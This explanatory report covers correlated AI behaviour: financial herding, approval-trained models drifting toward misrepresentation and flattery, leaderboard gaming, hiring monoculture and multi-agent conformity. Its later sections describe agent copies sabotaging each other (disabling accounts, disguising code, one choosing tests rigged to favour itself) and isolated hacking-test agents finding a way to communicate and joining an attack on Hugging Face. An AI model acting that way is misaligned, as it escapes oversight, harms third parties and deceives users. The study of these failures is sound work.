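Financial authorities have warned for several years that firms using similar AI models might trade alike. According to Treasury & Risk's *AI’s speed presents risks to financial markets* (2025), Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in February 2025 that generative AI could lead to herding and concentrate risk. *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Bank for International Settlements, identifies widespread use of similar models and training data as a possible source of market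 correlations. It notes that authorities have little data on how widely firms use AI.

The Financial Stability Board monitors the global financial system for the G20 countries. In October 2025, it found that regulators were still at an early stage in tracking these risks and that market correlations were among the hardest to monitor, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). A month later, *AI and Financial Stability*, a presentation by Oezcan (2025) of the board's secretariat, described the growth in AI use as "not yet transformational" but capable of amplifying existing weaknesses.

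These warnings rest on argument, not on an observed market crisis caused by similar AI models. Hansen and Lee said in their June 2026 presentation that the effects of AI adoption on whole markets had yet to appear. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, because authorities with so little data might not recognise one.

The argument itself is plausible. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how trading works, notes that markets can produce accurate prices even when individual traders are naive, as long as their errors are independent. Prices may therefore become inaccurate when thousands of agents make the same mistake.

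To detect the danger early, supervisors would need to know which firms use which models and data, and how much their holdings overlap. They would also need to compare the firms' risk limits, because ten firms with ten different models would still have to sell together if they held the same asset under the same limit.

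## Language models selected by audience approval

Companies that offer language models compete for the same users, and many judge a new version partly by how much people like its answers. They may ask paid raters, count users' votes or consult a public leaderboard. Because they keep the versions that people prefer, their models are all selected for approval, even if the companies never consult one another. Approval gradually changes how each model writes, so its effect doesn't depend on timing, unlike the damage done when trading firms with a common risk limit all sell at once.

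Approval is a proxy for usefulness. People can usually tell whether an answer is clear or whether code runs, and in those cases their votes reward quality. But they may also reward a made-up claim that sounds confident if they can't check it, or agreement if they want support.

### Training for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience and then measured how honest the models remained. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Every prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source. Each task used 1,024 source texts for training and a different 1,024 for testing.

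GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each source text, the model being trained wrote two messages, and each character commented on both and chose one.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. In text feedback, it also learned to predict all 20 characters' comments, which could show what had made a message appealing.

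After training, each model competed for votes against its original version, and a larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for problems. In the table, "lead" is the trained model's win rate minus 50 percent, in percentage points. The other rows give the share of messages with each problem.

| | Qwen, original | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, original | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
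|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: lead | – | 0.1 | 0.5 | – | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections: lead | – | 2.4 | 3.0 | – | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Social media: lead | – | 5.4 | 7.5 | – | 2.8 | 2.4 |
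| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

Each problem became more common in both models, except that Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training. In one example, the original pitch for a watch case did not mention its material, but the pitch written after text feedback described the case as silicone, which was not in the product description. In another, a post about a bombing raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

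### How much the audience explains

The paper's abstract makes gains and harms look more closely linked than they were. It pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, and the rise came from Llama with text feedback. In the rejection fine-tuning run, misrepresentation rose by only 5.7 percent. The election figures also come from two different models. Only the social media figures, a 7.5 percent gain with 188.6 percent more disinformation, come from a single run.

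Some of the large percentages are also based on few messages. Misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches rose by 57 percent with rejection fine-tuning, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. Qwen's sales hardly improved in that run, so the audience's preferences do not explain the increase well. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals, not with models fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages. Fine-tuning itself may therefore account for part of the increase.

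The word "disinformation" is too strong for what the test measured. GPT-4o flagged any number that did not appear in the source, so the test counted true figures from the model's memory and missed false claims without numbers. The test for populism looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which a candidate might use sincerely.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. The trained models again won more votes. On average, populist language rose by 19 percent and misrepresentation by 18 percent, but election disinformation did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6 percent. The increases in populist language and misrepresentation are therefore the best supported effects.

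The researchers also asked 38 people to choose between Llama's sales pitches from before and after text feedback. People preferred the later pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 percent, which is close to the simulated result. This supports using a simulated audience to predict which pitch people will like, but it doesn't show how customers would react if they received a case made of a different material from the one advertised. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might recognise fabricated claims and penalise them.

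The experiment involves less competition than its title suggests. During training, each model competed only against its own second draft, so neither lowered its standards in response to a rival. Most of the measures rose in both models because the same audience judged both, not because the models had agreed on anything. The models still did not converge on one style, since their rates of populist language ended further apart than they began.

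### How approval can reward flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them when it should correct them. It can arise from a common training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

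A slight preference among raters can become a fixed habit in a model. Suppose two answers are equally good but one flatters the user, and raters choose the flattering one 55 percent of the time. A model that fully maximises the predicted score will flatter every time, unless something else in the reward counts against it.

Whether raters have this preference depends on who they are and what they are judging. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human choices. They used a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

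| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. In the most relevant exception, Chatbot Arena, voters strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. The two answers in an Arena contest usually come from different models, so other differences between the answers may partly explain the votes.

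Automated raters can cause the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

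In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) question whether preference training is the main cause of flattery. They tested three open model families after each stage of training, using three measures of flattery. Before preference training, the models had learned to imitate example answers and already showed at least 92 percent as much flattery as they did afterward. Preference training raised flattery in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest later increase, 11.7 points in one model's agreement with users' opinions, came from a stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

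This is strong evidence that flattery can develop without preference training, at least in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Approval might still have had an indirect effect if developers chose example answers because people liked them. Commercial companies may also give users' reactions more weight. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users, and the company traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), OpenAI has also documented a training signal aimed at reducing flattery.

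### Flattery across developers

Cheng, Lee and colleagues provide the best comparison with people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They tested 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, on requests for personal advice, and compared the answers with professional columnists' advice and top-voted Reddit replies.

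The models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, according to the abstract, which apparently means 49 percentage points. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that humans affirmed the user's action 39 percent of the time and that the models' rates were 38 to 55 points higher. Even the model that affirmed users least often therefore did so about twice as often as humans.

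The human baseline may be unusually strict, because columnists and popular Reddit commenters can be blunter than a friend. The rate also leaves out answers that neither explicitly endorsed nor rejected the user's action. In the study's 2025 preprint, the typical model gave an explicit judgment on only about 29 percent of the advice questions. Cheng and colleagues found that the result held when they also counted implicit approval.

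The researchers also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which, according to other users, the poster had behaved badly. On average, the models in the preprint told the poster the opposite in 51 percent of cases. The human figure is zero because the researchers selected posts with that verdict, so the 51 percent is more informative than the comparison with humans.

All 11 models erred in the same direction, as expected if their developers were pursuing the same approval, though similar training data could also explain it. The size of the error varies much more between developers than its direction does. *SWAY* (2026) scored models on Reddit dilemmas in which the user stated a view. For moderately confident statements, three Claude models scored between 0.20 and 0.21, Google's Gemma 0.42, and models from Meta and Mistral 0.64 and 0.68. Developers evidently have considerable control over how far their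 models follow the common tendency.

### Choosing the best of many on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena publicly ranks language models by visitors' votes. Visitors submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment now depend partly on its scores.

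The ranking assumes that each model has a strength *π* and that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

*π*ᵢ/(*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ).

The published score is a rescaled logarithm of this strength. On the scale used in chess, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of contests, and an 11-point lead about 52 percent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million contests involving 243 models and found that some developers tested many versions privately and published only the best score. That score is partly luck, as with any best-of-*n* selection. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

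Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and they tested the effect with Cohere's models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The margins of error overlapped in each pair.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. Singh and colleagues also simulated private testing, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive.

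LMArena denies having favoured large companies. It says its policy, published in March 2024, let any developer test as many versions as capacity allowed. It promised to state this policy more explicitly, mark retired models and label some scores provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best version is a benefit of the site.

New votes correct for luck, and LMArena is probably right that this part of the advantage is small and temporary. But the new votes come from the same kind of audience, so a version that won because Arena voters like long answers or being agreed with will keep winning. More votes cannot show whether it serves other people equally well. Meta's highest-ranked Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference and differed from the model the company released.

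### Improvement or a better fit

Singh and colleagues tested whether a developer can fit a model to the Arena. They trained three copies of a Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena contests. They compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, and also tested each copy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
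|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the exam score fell slightly. Past Arena data is also more useful because some questions recur. Of the prompts Singh and colleagues collected in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January.

LMArena replies that ArenaHard differs from the Arena because its questions are fixed and a language model judges the answers. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6 percent correlation with the Arena's. But that correlation was measured on existing models and, as Goodhart's law suggests, might not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly improve results on Arena-like questions, but it doesn't measure how many points a model would gain on the leaderboard.

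The exam score stayed flat, but a multiple-choice exam can't measure whether an answer is clear or follows instructions, so the gain may still have helped people who ask Arena-like questions. The Arena also let people compare models from 42 developers on questions that ordinary users chose, instead of on fixed tests that developers could prepare for more easily. Singh and colleagues themselves said in a presentation of their work that large-scale evaluation by users can provide a valuable signal if it is done right.

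Researchers have to measure something other than approval to separate improvement from fit. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did this with 1,500 people and 30 decisions, such as investing money or forecasting share prices. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, then decided without AI, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to flatter more.

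The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning. Yet in tasks with a correct answer, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Across all tasks, it moved people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 experts surveyed had expected it to drive them apart. The chatbot's information evidently had more effect than its flattery, though the more flattering version brought people together less.

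### Does competition for users correct the fault?

The evidence suggests that users prefer flattery only up to a point. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot. They rated a flattering version about 9 percent higher in quality than one that did not flatter, trusted it more and were more willing to return to it. By contrast, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found an extra-flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

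The two results are compatible because the studies tested different amounts of flattery. Cheng's flattering chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, while Conlon and Schwardmann's went well beyond that level. People may prefer the current amount of flattery to none but dislike a larger amount. If so, competition would push developers towards a similar level and keep them there.

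The trend over time fits this explanation. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in flattery among newer ones. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that three models from 2024 agreed with users' opinions less than earlier models had, though they often took a neutral position instead of disagreeing.

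New features could increase flattery even if users' preferences stay the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Companies that compete by remembering their users may therefore make their models more flattering by accident.

In theory, competition can help even when no AI provider fully shares its users' goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives conditions under which a user can get a nearly optimal result from several competing providers. The main condition is that some weighted mixture of the providers' goals comes close to the user's own. A provider that agrees too readily and another that objects too readily could together meet this condition. If the pursuit of approval makes every provider agree too readily, no mixture of their goals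 will come close to the user's, and the guarantee no longer applies.

Competition is most likely to correct faults that users notice and dislike, such as broken code or excessive praise. It does much less to correct false claims that nobody checks or to prevent harm to people other than the user. After discussing their quarrels with the flattering chatbot, Cheng's participants felt more certain that they were right and were about 10 percent less willing to make amends. This also harmed the other people in those quarrels, who had no say in the chatbot's rating.

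## Similar models making the same choices

Companies that compete for users' approval still build their own models, but employers that want the best applicants may all buy the same screening tool, because each gains by using the most accurate one available. The result is a monoculture, in which one mistake in the tool's ranking affects every employer at once.

### How a better tool can lead to worse hiring

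In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that firms can hire worse people on average when they all use the same hiring algorithm, even if it is more accurate than any firm's own recruiter. In their model, two firms hire one person each. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiter or the algorithm. The recruiters make independent errors, while the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

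Suppose there are three candidates, and that Ana is worth 100 to a firm, Ben 10 and Cal nothing. One version of the model gives each possible ranking a probability proportional to

1/*φ*ᵈ,

where *d* is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order and *φ* measures accuracy. Let *φ* be 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm. A recruiter then puts Ana first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time.

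| Rankings used | Firm 1's average gain | Firm 2's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their recruiters | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Firm 1 uses the algorithm, firm 2 its recruiter | 49.9 | 46.8 |
| Both use the algorithm | 47.4 | 47.4 |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever its rival does, but when both switch, both are worse off than they were with their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's trip take longer.

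The loss comes from the second hire. If the first firm's recruiter overlooks Ana, the second firm's recruiter picks her 73 percent of the time. If the algorithm doesn't rank her first, it ranks her second only 69 percent of the time. As a result, both firms miss her in 12.4 percent of cases when they share the algorithm, compared with 11.6 percent when they use recruiters.

A much better algorithm would outweigh this effect. If *φ* were 3, each firm would gain 50 on average by using it. The harm is also small in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, about 4 percent in one with two firms and three candidates and 0.2 percent in another with three firms and four candidates. Sharing makes no difference under one standard model of ranking errors. Under another, with 15 candidates, the second firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy.

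*Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that overall results can improve greatly when firms that share a ranking of candidates treat it as information instead of simply following it. For example, a firm that expects every rival to pursue the top candidate might approach someone further down the list.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

A firm could buy its tool from a different company, but this helps only if that company's tool makes different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models to see whether their mistakes differ. They used the models' existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

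| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both models err | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or built on the same base design, were more likely to make the same mistake. More accurate models were also more likely to do so, even when they came from different companies. According to the study's statistical analysis of Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74 percent. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link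 between the two.

Shared mistakes distort tests in which one model grades another. Suppose a grader gets 80 percent of questions right, and a weaker model gets 60 percent right and fails every question the grader fails. If they choose the same wrong answer in 60 percent of these shared failures, the grader will accept wrong answers to 12 percent of all questions and score the weaker model at 72 percent. Kim and colleagues found that graders consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. The graders underrated more accurate models, because a grader cannot give credit for a right answer to a question it got wrong.

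The researchers also used the résumé ratings to simulate hiring. Each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had chosen independently at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. If all the firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75 percent would have received none.

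Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and getting an interview doesn't mean getting the job. In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person. Among firms that used language models, those that all shared a single model were the least likely to hire the applicants whom human raters had scored highest. Firms did best when they used recent models from five different companies. These models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their accuracy evidently mattered more than the diversity of the older models.

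Successful applicants, however, got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because they had offers from many firms and could choose among them. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Applicants who applied to 30 firms were about twice as likely to find a job as those who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

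### How much agreement should one expect?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined whether AI models make the same forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, which would make the three together only about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters.

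The method exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Any two models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, so their errors are correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the answers are "yes", and two models give random forecasts around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault.

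Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models', but this was because both were closer to the outcome. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, so it cannot rule out a small influence.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that the choice of baseline affects the leaderboard results too. The paper partly questions its authors' own work, since Garg and Raghavan helped write the earlier studies of leaderboards and hiring. Models can seem to agree too often simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 90 percent of easy questions and 30 percent of hard ones right, and half the questions are easy. Each model is then right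 60 percent of the time. If every question were equally hard, two independent models with this accuracy would both be right or both be wrong 52 percent of the time. With this mix of questions, the figure is 70 percent, even though the models are still independent on each question.

Jo and colleagues reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each answer option. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and some turned slightly negative.

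This correction may remove too much of the correlation, because it infers each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model makes the same mistake, the analysis attributes the mistake to the question's difficulty. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, they found almost no excess correlation. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can make any set of answers look independent.

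Three models may give the same wrong answer because the question was hard or because they had similar training. Either way, the second and third answers don't help the person who asked. The cause matters to anyone looking for a remedy, because using more varied models will help only if the models' similarity is the problem.

### Is one algorithm for everyone really worse?

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that people have exaggerated the danger to job applicants. The number of jobs does not depend on how many algorithms firms use. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A single algorithm would leave out the ten candidates it ranks lowest, but with 90 algorithms, a candidate could miss out even if every firm ranked her second, because each firm might rank a different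 person first.

This is a good reply to the claim that a shared algorithm leaves more people unemployed, but it is less convincing where the number of opportunities can change. A bank, for example, can refuse everyone who scores below some threshold, so a borrower whom a shared algorithm underrates might not get a loan anywhere.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several algorithms bring in more information than one, but point out that a single algorithm could combine it all. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates. Firms made the best hires when they all used the average of their separate estimates, slightly worse ones when each used its own estimate, and worse still when they all relied on one estimate. In practice, someone would have to pay to collect and combine all that information, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt this is feasible.

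They also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. They cite a proof that, when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one the firms reach. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it studies.

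A limit of two is not very reassuring by itself, because it allows firms to lose half the possible value. Typical losses may be much smaller, as they are in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples. But the ratio is meaningful only if the total value stays positive, and they also constructed cases in which some workers cost more than they produce and a shared algorithm turns an overall gain into a loss.

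Goodhart's law also becomes more of a problem when every firm uses the same algorithm, because a trick that raises an applicant's score would work at all of them rather than only some. Hedden and Raghavan reply that an average of many scores would be harder to game.

They are more concerned that a shared algorithm will stop learning. Suppose a good type of candidate performs badly by chance in the first few jobs. An algorithm that always recommends whoever looks best will stop recommending that type, so it will never collect the data needed to correct the error. If firms keep separate records, some will have had better luck with such candidates and will keep hiring them. In simulations of 1,000 successive choices between two options, groups that kept separate records identified the better option more often than a group with one shared record.

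### Training models to fail on different people

Developers could also try to produce accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask when this is possible with a single dataset. If three models each have a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant and their errors are independent, she has a 0.8 percent chance of being rejected by all three. If they always make the same mistake, her chance is 20 percent.

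The remedy for an error depends on its cause. Training usually involves some random choices, so a second run on the same data may produce a model that accepts someone the first one wrongly rejected. Cohen and colleagues prove that repeated runs help if the training method is "replicable", meaning that it usually produces the same model from different datasets when the random choices are the same. Errors then depend mainly on the random choices, so training again with new choices can correct them.

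Repeated runs cannot make up for missing data. Suppose the applicant's group makes up one person in 1,000. A random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37 percent chance of including nobody from that group, and every model trained on it may then reject her. With 5,000 people, that chance falls below 1 percent. These proofs concern programs that make yes-or-no decisions, so they do not directly show how to make language models more varied.

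### Copies of one model

Agents that run on the same model with similar instructions have even more in common. In one of Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them each created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, though they could have warned one another.

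The agents had no evident incentive to choose the same branch name, and those that started together had little chance to copy one another, so their common origin is the most likely explanation.

A duplicate name does little harm, but similar behaviour can cause problems when agents compete for a limited resource. For example, Anthropic's agents flooded a job queue with millions of requests. Their common origin may not be the main reason, because any agent that asked less often would probably have lost its place to the others. Different models might therefore have flooded the queue too.

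The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, a player earns more in each round by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone earns more if they all cooperate than if they all defect. The agents could talk to one another, yet they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which greatly reduced their rewards. They all had an incentive to defect, and their timing suggests they also reasoned alike. Comparing them with groups of different models would help separate the two causes.

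Anthropic expects agents in real use to behave less uniformly, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models. But the leaderboard results suggest that using different companies' models may add less variety than one would hope.

Copies can also learn to divide up their work. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum for coordinating and identical instructions to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Agents running on Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. A separate group of agents, each assigned to one part of the code, found 21 with about a quarter as much computing. The two groups found only 12 flaws in common. The two methods were about equally efficient in the parts of the code that both searched, so the forum's main benefit may have been that agents could choose where to look.

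### Copies with incompatible goals

Copies of the same model don't necessarily cooperate when their instructions conflict. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs. Some disguised their own code as another agent's.

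Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each model, for four hours at a time. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, often after agents had explained their conflicting instructions and asked for a person to decide. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never settled. However, the newer Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce.

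A truce did not always serve the users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test which language performed best and let the winner take over. In one of these runs, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The other two agents eventually accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions.

### Agreement without a reward

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia removed the incentive in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, the 2026 *Science Advances* study mentioned earlier. In that study, groups of agents came to agree on one of two meaningless options.

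An earlier version of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), gives a formula for how agents respond to a majority. An agent picks the first option with probability

½[1 + tanh(*βm*)],

where *m* is the share of the group that favours the first option minus the share that favours the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly the agent follows the group. Suppose 60 percent of the others favour the first option, so that *m* is 0.2. An agent with a *β* of 0 ignores them and picks that option half the time. With a *β* of 1, it does so 60 percent of the time, which merely preserves the majority. With a *β* of 3, it does so 77 percent of the time, so the majority grows.

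A group needs a *β* above roughly half the natural logarithm of its size to reach complete agreement in a reasonable time. That is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, *β* falls as the group grows, which limits how many agents can agree. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size they tested. These models are now old. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the results do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

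Here, the agents' shared model determines how strongly they follow a majority, while the random starting opinions and later chance determine which option wins. With the branch names, the model seems to have determined the choice itself.

A majority can override a model's own preference. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. They represented this preference by adding a bias *h* to the formula, replacing *βm* with *β*(*m* + *h*). For example, with a *β* of 2 and an *h* of 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first option 60 percent of the time, but only 4 percent of the time if 95 percent of the group favours the second.

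In one test, 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B chose whether to classify people by gender identity or biological sex. When the group started evenly divided, it always settled on gender identity. When 90 percent started with biological sex, the group nearly always stayed with that view. But on energy, groups came to favour renewables over fossil fuels from every starting point tested.

De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. The word is misleading for a contested political question, where neither answer is clearly misaligned. They also warn that "small numbers" of hostile agents could permanently change a group's view, but in their example these agents made up 41 percent of the combined group. There, 35 agents that never changed their view shifted 50 ordinary ones, and the new view lasted after the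 35 had left.

Group size can also reverse a preference. City St George's, a London university, describes an experiment in which agents running on a Llama model chose between the words "straight" and "gay". Individual agents preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Testing one copy of the model would have given the wrong prediction for these larger groups.

A common goal does not prevent this kind of failure. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose the better of two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running on other models. They tended to agree on what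 everyone already knew, and either left out the decisive facts or gave them too little weight.

A developer could reduce conformity by having each agent commit to an answer before it sees the others'. That would not have stopped 18 agents from choosing the same branch name, since they had probably not seen one another's choices. More varied models or instructions might have prevented it. Neither change would help much with the job queue if each agent could still get ahead by sending more requests. The developer would have to limit or penalize those requests.

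## Agents under one test score and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills and meant each agent to work alone on its own task, with no way to reach the internet or other agents. The agents faced the same kind of test, mostly ran on one model and found a way to exchange messages. Any of these facts could help explain what they did.

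OpenAI published its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research also investigated, working at OpenAI's offices for six days and covering about 1,300 transcripts (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. Many of their figures are therefore estimates.

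### From a request for help to an attack

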